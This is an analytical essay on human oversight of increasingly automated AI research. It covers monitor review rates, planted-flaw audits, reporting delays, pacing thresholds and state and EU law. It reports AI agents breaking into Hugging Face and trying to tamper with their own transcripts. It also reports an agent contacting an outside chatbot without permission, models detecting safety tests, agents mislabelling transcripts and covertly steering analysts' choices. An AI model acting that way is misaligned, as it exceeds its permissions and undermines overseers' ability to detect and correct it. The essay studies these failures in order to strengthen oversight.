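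One remedy comes from financial regulation. US broker-dealers must name the individuals who supervise their automated systems, and the article suggests that companies do the same for highly autonomous AI. The supervisor would need the authority to pause the system and would have to understand it well enough to know when to do so. Companies could also require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. Otherwise, each new generation would add another layer of AI choices between the last human decision and the system in use. However, appointing a supervisor does not ensure that she can understand the system, even though it gives her a reason to try.

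### Three stages of delegation

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research call the transfer of AI research to AI agents "Handoff" and divide it into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions about it.

Companies have delegated the execution of research to AI more than any other part of it. Agents write most of Anthropic's new code. They also generate and filter training data and supply the scores that steer a model's learning. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes agents that proposed ideas, ran experiments and refined their approach to the open problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision. People can delegate execution and still answer for the results. The head of a biology laboratory rarely handles the samples herself, but she can defend the results if she knows how her staff produced them and has checked their work.

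Review is also moving to AI. Automated monitors read what the agents do and flag possible misconduct, and further layers of AI filter and summarise the flags before a person sees them. AI agents also help build tests for new models and analyse the results. Adding more agents does not necessarily improve the checking. The same Anthropic blog reports that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. Those teams were solving problems, not checking one another's work, so the finding suggests a risk for AI review but does not demonstrate it.

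Decision-making is the least advanced stage. Pistillo and colleagues split it into setting directions (choosing research questions and experiments) and authorisation (approving steps that would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong). People still make the most important decisions of both kinds. The evidence of change concerns direction-setting. Agents designed every experiment in one Anthropic project, and companies say their models are getting better at research judgement. Pistillo and colleagues expect authorisation to follow, but they cite no case of a company formally giving it to an AI system.

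A company might want to remove human steps from its research to save time. Anthropic found that its Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. If the waiting disappeared and nothing else changed, each session would finish in about a fifth of the time. Research as a whole would speed up by less, since experiments take time to run, but a company would see every remaining human step as a delay that a competitor could avoid.

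### What people still read

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, each the record of one agent session, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues calculate that agents produce 50 to 100 million a week and that people read at most one in a million.

These are Anthropic's own figures, and they cover only its most-used internal platform. They also count only dedicated safety review. An engineer also oversees her agent when she reads the code it has written or refuses it permission to delete a file, but neither action is counted among the 50. The figures therefore show how few sessions reach someone whose job is to look for misconduct, but not that people ignore everything else the agents do.

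OpenAI's reports imply that its monitoring escalated between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 internal coding sessions for human review. This rate looks much higher than Anthropic's, but the two companies may divide agent work into sessions differently, and a person may not have read every escalated case closely.

### The chance of catching a flaw

A reviewer catches a flaw only if a monitor flags the transcript, a person reads it and the reader recognises what is wrong. The chance of all three is

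P(caught) = P(flagged) × P(read, if flagged) × P(recognised, if read)

Anthropic's figures give a value for the second term, 50 in 100,000 or 0.05%, only if people choose at random which flagged transcripts to read. The other percentages in this table are invented to show how the terms interact.

| Case | Flagged | Read | Recognised | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaw, readers choose at random | 90% | 0.05% | 80% | 0.036% |
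| Ordinary flaw, AI ranks the flags | 90% | 50% | 80% | 36% |
| Subtle flaw, AI ranks the flags | 40% | 1% | 50% | 0.2% |

Anthropic's readers see cases that automated filters have already selected, not a random sample, so the real chance could be far higher than 0.036%. In the table, good ranking makes an ordinary flaw a thousand times more likely to be caught without people reading any more transcripts. The ratio of 50 to 100,000 does not prove that human review is useless.

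Ranking helps much less with subtle flaws. The filter will probably give a low rank to a transcript that barely triggers the monitor, particularly if the filter and monitor are versions of the same model. If half of all flaws were ordinary and half subtle, the company could truthfully report that it caught 18% of all flaws while missing 499 of every 500 subtle ones. The number of readers also limits how many flaws can be caught. If 500 transcripts in one week contained serious flaws, people would read only a tenth of them even with a perfect ranking.

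Reviewers are more likely to catch a mistake that an agent repeats than a single act of sabotage, because each repetition gives them another chance to find it. Suppose an agent makes the same ordinary mistake in 1,000 sessions and reviewers choose which sessions to read at random. If each session is an independent chance to catch the mistake, they have about a 30% chance of finding at least one example.

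The last term, recognition, may be the hardest to improve. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that the computer scientist Nihar Shah found two prominent AI research agents had broken research integrity norms in ways that were not obvious. Expertise doesn't fully protect a reader either. The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six people is a small sample, but an AI-written summary could similarly draw experts' attention away from something they would otherwise notice.

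### Tests with planted flaws

The formula has little practical use until someone measures its terms. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws throughout the agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. If a company planted 200 flaws and its whole system caught 150, the miss rate would be 25%.

US regulators already require comparable tests in other fields. The Transportation Security Administration adds fictitious weapons to the live X-ray images that airport screeners watch, and records how often the screeners notice them. Clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose correct results they do not know alongside patient samples, or face sanctions. The airport test mainly measures whether screeners recognise a weapon in an image already in front of them. AI companies need a more complex test that also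 measures whether the transcript ever reached a person.

Apollo has run such campaigns against automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI. Pistillo and colleagues found no public test of the human reviewers who come after the monitors. Anthropic says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its summarising and human review steps, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work. Apollo has some interest in recommending a test it carries out itself, but the gap it identifies is real, and a company could hire someone else to run the test.

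Tests with planted flaws would probably overstate how well review works. Pistillo and colleagues warn that both human reviewers and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. A reviewer who knows that planted cases are arriving this month may read more carefully than usual. Testers can also plant only the flaws they think of, while the worrying cases come from AI systems that may hide problems better than the testers can. A high miss rate would therefore be strong evidence that review is failing, but a low one would be weaker evidence that it works.

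Planted cases also take up readers' limited time. If Anthropic's readers received ten a week, a fifth of what they read would be planted. If they missed none of the 300 cases planted over 30 weeks, the company could be fairly confident that they missed fewer than 1% of such cases, but by then it would probably have replaced the models. Companies would have to add readers or accept rougher estimates.

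### The study behind the 86% figure

Pistillo and colleagues also doubt that human approval guarantees a human decision. They cite a trial from *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin. In 86% of cases, people chose the option their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour.

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes a study in which researchers recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 11 chose to work without it. Each analyst had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end an advice programme for its members, and made four choices of method, each between two reasonable options. For each choice, the researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour,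 without telling the analyst. The agent had to argue for that option, but it could not misrepresent the data and had to change its position if the evidence went against it.

Analysts matched the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with about half the time had there been no influence. If the agent never drove anyone away from the option it preferred, it changed about 36% of all the choices, or nearly three-quarters of those that would otherwise have gone against it. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the match rate for each choice: 92% for how to measure productivity, 90% for how to weight the data, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for which farms to include.

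Analysts who had already stated a preference were somewhat harder to persuade. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. That comparison is the best evidence that the agent changed minds, because it separates persuasion from the ordinary second thoughts people have during a task.

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of the analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. If the random assignment split the 50 analysts about evenly, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The researchers think the final choice was less open to influence because it depended more on the calculated results and a fixed threshold for success. But the agent had already influenced the analysts' choices of method, which produced those results.

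Anthropic acknowledges that the study covered only one task and that the researchers deliberately set the agents to support particular options, as UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* notes. Everyday influence may be weaker. Both options were reasonable each time, so the analysts were not approving bad work. The 50 analysts who used the agent finished in a median of 65 minutes, and three made serious errors of method. The 11 who worked alone took a median of 90 minutes, and six made serious errors, but they were less experienced on average, so the agent may not explain the difference. The 86% figure does not measure how often people would approve a dangerous proposal. A test with planted flaws would measure that much more directly.

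The study is more troubling for answerability because 77% of the analysts afterwards used the agent's arguments in at least one explanation, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments came from. Just over half of those who answered a closing questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. The Transmitter describes a similar result for estate agents, who relied on a manipulated listing price as heavily as students did but mostly denied doing so.

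If a regulator asks an approving officer to explain her decision, the officer may repeat fluent reasons that the AI supplied. The regulator could also ask what the best alternative was and what evidence would have made her choose it, which would be harder to answer from the AI's summary. Before she decides, the company could have a second agent argue for the alternative, since people seem to adopt an agent's assumptions more readily when it argues only one side.

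### Decisions reserved for people

Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which decisions they will never leave to AI. Their candidates include:

- starting an expensive training run or scaling up an experiment
- deploying a model, inside the company or outside it
- weakening the oversight of AI agents
- using a partly trained model as the basis for further development
- delaying or pausing work after a risk assessment
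- retiring or replacing a model

No company has published a complete list of the decisions that will require human approval no matter how capable its agents become. Anthropic has said it is considering such a requirement for "certain decisions", without naming them. The list of research tasks that companies use to report automation levels is not a substitute. It includes choosing the next experiment and committing large amounts of computing power, but not relaxing the monitoring of agents.

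A list of decisions reserved for humans would replace a general promise of human oversight with specific claims that outsiders can check. For example, an auditor could ask for the approval record of every training run above a certain size and see who signed it. Pistillo and colleagues would add disclosures of how often people reject deliberately flawed proposals for reserved decisions, and of any case in which an AI agent made such a decision anyway.

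The Anthropic experiment suggests a weakness in any list that covers only final approvals. Suppose a company reserves the decision to release a model for a person, but agents choose which tests to run, discard results they consider unreliable and write the summary. The approver may decide freely from the summary, but the agents may already have determined the outcome by what they left out. Pistillo and colleagues cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which tends to belong to whoever prepares the options. The company could also reserve the choice of tests for a person and have somebody recalculate a sample of the results from the raw data.

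A person with 400 approvals a day will not study any of them, so only some decisions should be reserved for people. US regulation of AI medical devices offers a way to keep that list short. Under the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) Predetermined Change Control Plans, a manufacturer and the regulator agree in advance which changes the company may make to a device without new authorisation. An AI company could likewise let agents adjust experiments within agreed limits and send anything outside them to a person. Rost calls the plans the most transferable innovation among the cases he studied, but warns that a capable system might learn to exploit the limits.

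### When the governed system shapes its own evaluation

Planted flaws and reserved decisions both produce facts that a company can disclose. Rost, who runs the Superintelligence Governance Institute, argues that disclosure becomes much less effective once the governed party shapes its own evaluation. He compares six existing arrangements, from sentencing tools to the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, and finds several kinds of opacity. Forced disclosure fixes the simplest kind, trade secrecy, but doesn't fix two of the others.

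Rost uses the term "adversarial opacity" for cases where a system detects an evaluation and changes its behaviour. He reports that frontier models recognise safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy. Even with a model's weights and complete training logs, an evaluator might not know how it will act in real use. In self-referential opacity, the governed party designs the test, runs it and interprets the result, so outsiders receive only its judgement of itself. Delegating research to AI could combine both problems if AI agents help write the tests for their successors and filter the evidence about their own conduct.

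Rost says that a highly capable system would count against his theory if, for example, its opacity were ordinary secrecy that disclosure could cure. Anthropic's August Risk Report comes close, because it concerned some of the most capable models in the world, yet METR needed only the private version to see what the public one understated. Rost could reply that one arrangement may involve several kinds of opacity at once, which he does allow for. That reply is fair, but it makes his theory harder to refute.

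Rost's argument is strongest for test results. Transcripts of ordinary work are different because they record what agents did when they had less reason to suspect a test. Disclosing them remains useful as long as the agents cannot affect what the records contain. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, however, AI agents mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. These staged scenarios don't show how often this happens inside companies, but they are a good reason to keep agents from controlling the logs or choosing which ones people read. Rost suspects that a system's ability to respond to oversight matters more than its raw capability. A very powerful climate model might be easier to govern by disclosure than a weaker system that behaved strategically.

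Rost's six cases cannot settle whether governance fails because AI systems are more capable. Rost alone rated each arrangement on six dimensions, such as legitimacy and accountability. One case, nuclear safeguards, is an analogy. In the other five, ordered from the least to the most capable systems, he gave three poor ratings to sentencing tools, one to medical devices, three to the EU AI Act, four to the UK's AI Security Institute and six to voluntary commitments. The last case pairs the most capable systems with the weakest institutions. Rost acknowledges that little pattern remains without it, so the failures may come from the rules being voluntary rather than from the systems being capable.

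He also observes that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding the system. This suggests a way to preserve some answerability when the people in charge of AI research can no longer keep up with it. An officer can honestly justify refusing a training run by saying that nobody showed her it was safe, but to approve one she needs to understand the case for it. A company could therefore treat any reserved decision as refused unless the person responsible can explain the approval in her own words and defend it to someone who has seen the evidence. The rule would block some good proposals, and more of them as the agents' work became harder to follow, so a company that adopted it alone would risk falling behind its competitors.

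## Whether oversight can act fast enough

An officer who refuses every proposal she cannot explain protects nobody if the warning reaches her after the damage. Oversight is timely when people can notice a problem, tell someone with authority, decide what to do and do it before harm arrives or AI capabilities move on. The total response time is

detection + reporting + decision + action

and one slow stage can use up all the time that the others save.

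### The arithmetic of delay

The progress made while overseers wait equals the length of the delay multiplied by the speed-up in research. METR estimates that Anthropic is already improving its models about twice as fast as it was a year or two ago, and Chan and colleagues calculate that full automation could raise the pace tenfold.

| Delay | Progress at twice today's pace | Progress at ten times today's pace |
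|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 6 days | 1 month |
| 15 days | 1 month | 5 months |
| 90 days (a quarterly report) | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 2 years | 10 years |

At the tenfold pace, a company with 15 days to report an incident could stay silent while the field advanced by five months.

Suppose a government wants never to fall behind by more than a month's worth of research at today's pace. If research moved ten times faster, all four stages would have to fit into three days. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would give companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. Reporting alone could use up all three days before any official had read the report.

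Annual reports were already too slow to keep up with AI in 2025. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why they added an interim update to the International AI Safety Report within a year of its first edition. Between January and August, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with a 50% success rate grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours.

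How quickly harm happens doesn't depend on the pace of research. If a break-in takes three days, a 15-day deadline is already too long to help stop it. Action can also be the slowest stage. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. They are more hopeful about computer security, where attacks and defences could both move at the speed of AI systems.

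### Three incidents from 2026

| Incident | Dates | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July: the attack. 16 July: Hugging Face discloses it. 20 July: OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them. 26 August: OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports. | 9 days to the start of containment, 46 to a full public account |
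| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | June: the access. September: the government receives a report. | At least 63 days |
| An agent in an OpenAI training run contacts an outside chatbot without permission | 20 September: the contact. By 25 September: OpenAI reports it and announces a wider pause. | At most 5 days to disclosure |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's August technical report and the surrounding press coverage. Slow detection caused most of the early delay, since the victim announced the break-in four days before OpenAI worked out who had done it. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents also tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which an investigator would want to read. Under a rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery, the 72 hours would have begun on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

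The dates for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, are approximate and come from secondary accounts. Even the shortest gap they allow, from 30 June to 1 September, would contain about 21 months of progress at the tenfold pace. The dates also don't show whether someone noticed the access late or noticed it early and reported it late. A legal deadline would fix late reporting but not late detection, which better monitoring would fix.

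OpenAI responded much faster in September. The Press Trust of India dates the incident to 20 September and says OpenAI stopped the training run. According to unconfirmed timings, the first automated flag came 15 minutes after the event, and the shutdown came two and a half hours after human review began. These timings omit how long the flag waited for a reviewer. If it had waited ten hours overnight, the agent would have had nearly 13 hours before the shutdown, not two and three-quarters. Companies that publish response times should therefore measure them from the event to the shutdown.

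Some failures last much longer because they set off no alarm. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report of the same name, highlights an eleven-month gap in the company's safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. If AI progress were ten times faster, a lapse of the same length would span about nine years of progress at today's pace.

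### Backlogs and the time needed for repairs

A monitor that flags a problem in minutes achieves little if the flag waits in a long queue for review. Suppose a company's reviewers can read 50 serious cases a week and normally receive 45. A new model sets off 500 flags in one week, so the reviewers read 50 and carry over 450. Once new cases return to 45 a week, the backlog shrinks by only five a week and takes 90 weeks to clear. If the reviewers read cases in order of arrival, the last one from the surge waits nine weeks.

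In an ordinary week, this company would look adequately staffed, with 11% more capacity than it needs. If it doubled its reviewers right after the surge, it would take just over eight weeks to clear the queue. Spare capacity therefore matters more than average capacity, especially because the surge would probably come with a new model, when the company knows least about how its agents behave.

Pistillo and colleagues expect overloaded reviewers to rubber-stamp AI work or hand more of the reviewing to other agents. They quote a developer acknowledging that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. In serious cases, a company could avoid that choice by pausing a flagged job until someone has read the flag. The company would then lose computing time during a backlog, but a suspect agent would not keep working. This would also give the company a reason to make its monitors less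 sensitive, so an auditor would need to check that it had not reduced the number of flags for convenience.

Repairs add more time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The count doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but the delay suggests that a company may need weeks to repair its defences even without an emergency.

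### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

A trigger threshold can shorten the decision stage, because people agree in advance which measurement will set off which duty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains one for automated research. Under the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three parts:

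- Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and at double the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, extra compute or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

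A company at the threshold, where the rate of progress doubles, would make two years of progress in one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81, so the company would gain about 81-fold in a single year. Doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, since twice the input may not produce twice the progress.

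Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, and test its models' alignment systematically. It also plans to become better at finding holes in its safeguards than the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting them. It will publish its progress and have an outside expert review it, under the same plans. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic completed a version of the bug bounty goal on 6 October, before it declared the threshold met.

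The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry. For example, a developer should be able to show that even its most privileged insiders, including the chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February the company dropped a firmer commitment from an earlier policy, which was to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe.

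Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article written with an AI co-author, traces how Anthropic's statements changed while it was preparing to sell shares:

- 26 October: its prospectus warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- 2 November: it said it might "imminently meet" the threshold, and admitted that it had missed an acceleration in the past until after it occurred.
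- 9 November: the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 said Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
- 10 November: a new filing said Anthropic had determined that the threshold was met, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. It also makes sense to act on expectations, because faster progress shows up in benchmark scores only after the research that produced it is finished.

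It is unclear whether Anthropic's determination was late. METR thought it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, 118 days before the determination. Zinner notes, however, that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. thezvi quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read METR's November assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. If the July date is right, detection and decision took almost four months.

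A threshold based on expectations is hard for outsiders to check. The filing does not name the future models, give a date or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic therefore decides when it has crossed the threshold that binds it, using forecasts the public cannot see.

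When Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, it was also still "evaluating the implications". Sam McCandlish had said in a 5 November post, which ETV Bharat reproduces, that a report on where the company stood against its policy would follow in the coming weeks. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* says Anthropic was considering changes to the policy to preserve human control over model development. A threshold saves time only if the response is ready when the company reaches it, and Anthropic had prepared its safety projects better than its decision about how fast to continue.

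### Pacing by reallocation and by waiting

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help build the capacity to pace automated AI development, which means being able to limit how fast capabilities grow. Fist and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, complain that the letter could cover almost any policy. They propose a strategy in two parts:

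1. Specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them by careful analysis.
2. If a company exceeds a threshold, encourage it to move staff and compute out of that research. They could go into spreading existing AI more widely, or into work that makes further automation safer.

For example, a company that crossed a threshold might reassign half the chips running its automated researchers, using some to serve customers and the rest to test monitoring systems. AI capabilities might still improve much faster than today. The aim is to prevent a jump as large as Claude Mythos, which was much better at hacking than earlier models, from happening every week or every day.

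The strategy might also attract people who disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is coming. Someone who expects progress to level off should have little objection to a limit that applies only if progress becomes extremely fast. But the two sides would have to agree on how to measure the pace of progress. In August, Fist and colleagues observed that Anthropic's own benchmarking suggested a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up. A threshold tied to one of these measures could therefore have been crossed while the other showed nothing unusual.

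They offer some possible thresholds as illustrations, not proposals. One is a set rate of improvement on benchmarks that models have not yet mastered. Another is an AI system that finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. A third is a series of incidents in which misaligned AI causes more than a given amount of harm within a given period. The last would be the easiest to defend politically, but it would start the response only after people had been hurt.

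Fist and colleagues want CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, to write the guidelines in advance, including how to move researchers and compute without bankrupting the companies. They do not ask anyone to commit to following the guidelines, and crossing a threshold would only lead officials to consider a reallocation. The plan would save officials the time needed to devise a response, but they would still have to debate whether to use it.

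Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a more automatic brake. He still regards stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but he wants legislation to include speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

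A fixed wait slows research proportionally more as research gets faster. Suppose a model needs 60 days to produce its successor. A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by less than a quarter, to 74 days. If automation cuts the work to six days, the same wait more than triples the cycle, to 20 days. However good the automated researchers became, a company could complete at most 26 cycles a year, or four to six with the wait that Amodei recommends. The limit wouldn't cover improvements that need no new frontier model, such as better tools for the existing one.

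The Hugging Face dates give a rough test of these waiting periods. OpenAI began containing its agents nine days after the attack started, just within a 14-day wait. Outsiders needed 46 days to get a full account, which only the longer wait would allow. Two weeks may therefore be enough for a company to discover that something has gone wrong, but probably not for anyone else to work out why.

### Rules written in advance, and how they age

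Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare their responses in advance and activate them as evidence arrives, because ordinary lawmaking would be too slow. Fist and colleagues add that the public would demand action after a serious accident, and a government without a plan might choose something crude, such as the recently proposed ban on new AI data centres. Such a ban would slow AI research but also block the use of new computing power for other problems. Preparation would help even if officials never followed the plan exactly, because they would already know which companies to call, which powers they had and which measures would do the least damage.

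The usual objection is that nobody can write good thresholds for a technology that changes this quickly. Anthropic's experience supports this. The company says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that the company's best task-based tests of automated research had become too easy to separate one model from the next. Anthropic also issued five versions of its safety policy between 24 February and 8 July, about one revision every five weeks.

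Advocates of thresholds can reply that a rule with a review date need not become obsolete. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic promised to re-evaluate its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards. A regulator could likewise revise its thresholds on a schedule and keep the old ones in force until it had agreed on replacements. But at the tenfold pace, a yearly review would come after ten years' worth of progress, so reviewing the thresholds with each new generation of models would keep up better.

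Frequent revision creates a different problem if the company revises its own limits, because it can remove a limit just as it reaches it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company has always been able to change its policy and has said it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. It would help if anyone responsible for a threshold could tighten it immediately but loosen it only at a scheduled review and with the agreement of somebody outside the company.

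Some thresholds also stay useful longer than others. Anthropic's doubling test should outlast a pass mark on a benchmark, because it compares present progress with progress from a time when AI contributed little to research, and that record will not change. But Anthropic must also estimate how fast it would be moving today without AI, which nobody can observe.

### AI-assisted regulators

Software could do some of the oversight faster than people can. Ordinary software could compare a company's list of training runs with its signed approvals and report a missing signature within seconds. It could not assess whether an approval was sensible, so a regulator with a small staff might use AI systems to read technical records, compare them with earlier reports and pick out cases for people to investigate.

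Fist and colleagues describe an "AI inspector" that both sides trust. It would read confidential records, give a minimal answer, such as whether a company had kept an agreement, and then wipe its memory. They warn that a company could prepare material to trick the inspector, and they expect new tricks and new defences to keep emerging in response to each other. They would use several inspection methods and check whether the results agree.

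There is some evidence that automated checking works on narrow problems. Anthropic compared its automated search for holes in its biological-weapons filters with the bug bounties it ran between April and September, and judged that the search had met the goal of at least matching the participants. But the company assessed its own success, and holes in a filter are easier to recognise than bad judgement in a research plan.

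Agreement between two AI systems means less if they make the same mistakes. The chance that both miss a problem is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, if the first missed)

Suppose the company's monitor and the regulator's system each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, 10 in every 1,000 dangerous actions get past both. If the regulator's system comes from the same model family as the company's and misses 80% of whatever the company's monitor missed, 80 in every 1,000 get past both. A regulator who assumed independence would underestimate that number by a factor of eight.

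Using models from different developers should make shared mistakes less likely, though the developers may train on similar data with similar methods. Some checks, such as comparing electricity use with declared training runs, should therefore involve no AI model, and people should read a random sample of the records that no system flagged. Anthropic's policy similarly recommends that, once research is largely automated, analyses of AI threats consider the possibility that AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence.

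AI can speed up detection and reporting more safely than it can speed up decisions. Fist and colleagues argue that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to redirect resources across companies and markets, and speed can't give an algorithm that legitimacy. But a regulator could let software impose a short, reversible hold. For example, a serious flag could pause a training job for 24 hours while a named official decides whether the job may resume. If the flag came within 15 minutes, the whole process would fit easily into the three days allowed at the tenfold pace. The company would lose a day of computing to a mistaken hold, so the official could tolerate far more mistaken holds than mistaken decisions to resume.

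## What makes the rules binding

A regulator's 24-hour hold on a training job protects people only if the company has to obey it. Another rule might require an outsider to test every new model before the company uses it internally. Four things can make rules like these binding.

- Promise: the company publishes the rule as its own policy. If it skips a test, customers and staff may trust it less, but it can also rewrite the policy first.
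- Contract or market condition: a large bank refuses to buy from the company unless it follows the rule. The bank can sue or leave, but the public has no say if the two of them later agree to drop the term.
- Legal duty: a statute requires the test, and a court can fine the company for skipping it. The company can't rewrite the statute, though it may decide that the fine is worth paying.
- Power to stop: an official can order the company to switch off an untested model. This deals with the danger directly, provided that somebody knows the model exists and can turn it off.

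### The laws and the White House Accord

In 2026 the main instruments were US state laws, the European Union's AI Act and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how the California, New York and EU laws treat AI that a company uses internally. President Trump and six technology companies signed the accord in September, according to Business Standard.

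| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Frontier developers, with the main duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Similar developers, if their models have a link to New York | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models; the Code covers only companies that sign it | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
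| Internal use | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Probably covered once a company builds the model into a system for its own use | Monitoring during training and deployment |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | None |
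| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Outside evaluation of some models, but no general audit | Yes, with no common auditor or method |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | None |
| Enforcement | State attorney general, since January 2026 | Begins in January 2027 | European Commission, since August 2026 | None |

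Illinois has a related statute, SB 315. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, list it with the California and New York laws among those their bill would displace. As of early December 2026, there appear to have been no public fines under any of these laws.

The accord provides for more outside scrutiny than either state law in the table, but it has the least force of the three. Each company agrees to maintain technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the findings and makes sure problems get fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

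A signatory that ignored the accord would risk little more than embarrassment. US consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so the Federal Trade Commission might pursue a company that falsely told customers it had an outside auditor. That ban wouldn't apply to a company that openly withdrew from the accord, because it wouldn't be deceiving anyone.

### Internal use in the statutes

California and New York both define deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company, so companies must publish reports when they release a model. For internal use, they give the state only confidential summaries of the risks. Kwon and Casper point out that these summarize the company's own assessments, without the underlying test data, and that neither law gives the state a way to verify them.

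Both laws also require a company to review its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Suppose a company lets 50 agents use a new model for research in January, 500 in February and 5,000 in March. It could reasonably call January an experiment and March extensive use. Neither law specifies whether "extensive" depends on the number of agents, the length of time or the company's reliance on their work.

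The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March the system may be far more capable, although no single adjustment looked important enough to report.

The EU AI Act applies to internal use less directly. It covers a system that a company puts into service "for own use", and a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble treats a model inside such a system as if it were on the market. The exemption for scientific research probably doesn't cover a company that uses AI to develop commercial models. But the Code of Practice requires a detailed report on a model only when the company places it on the market. For a model that stays internal, Kwon and Casper expect European officials to see mainly the company's general safety framework and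 reports of any serious incidents.

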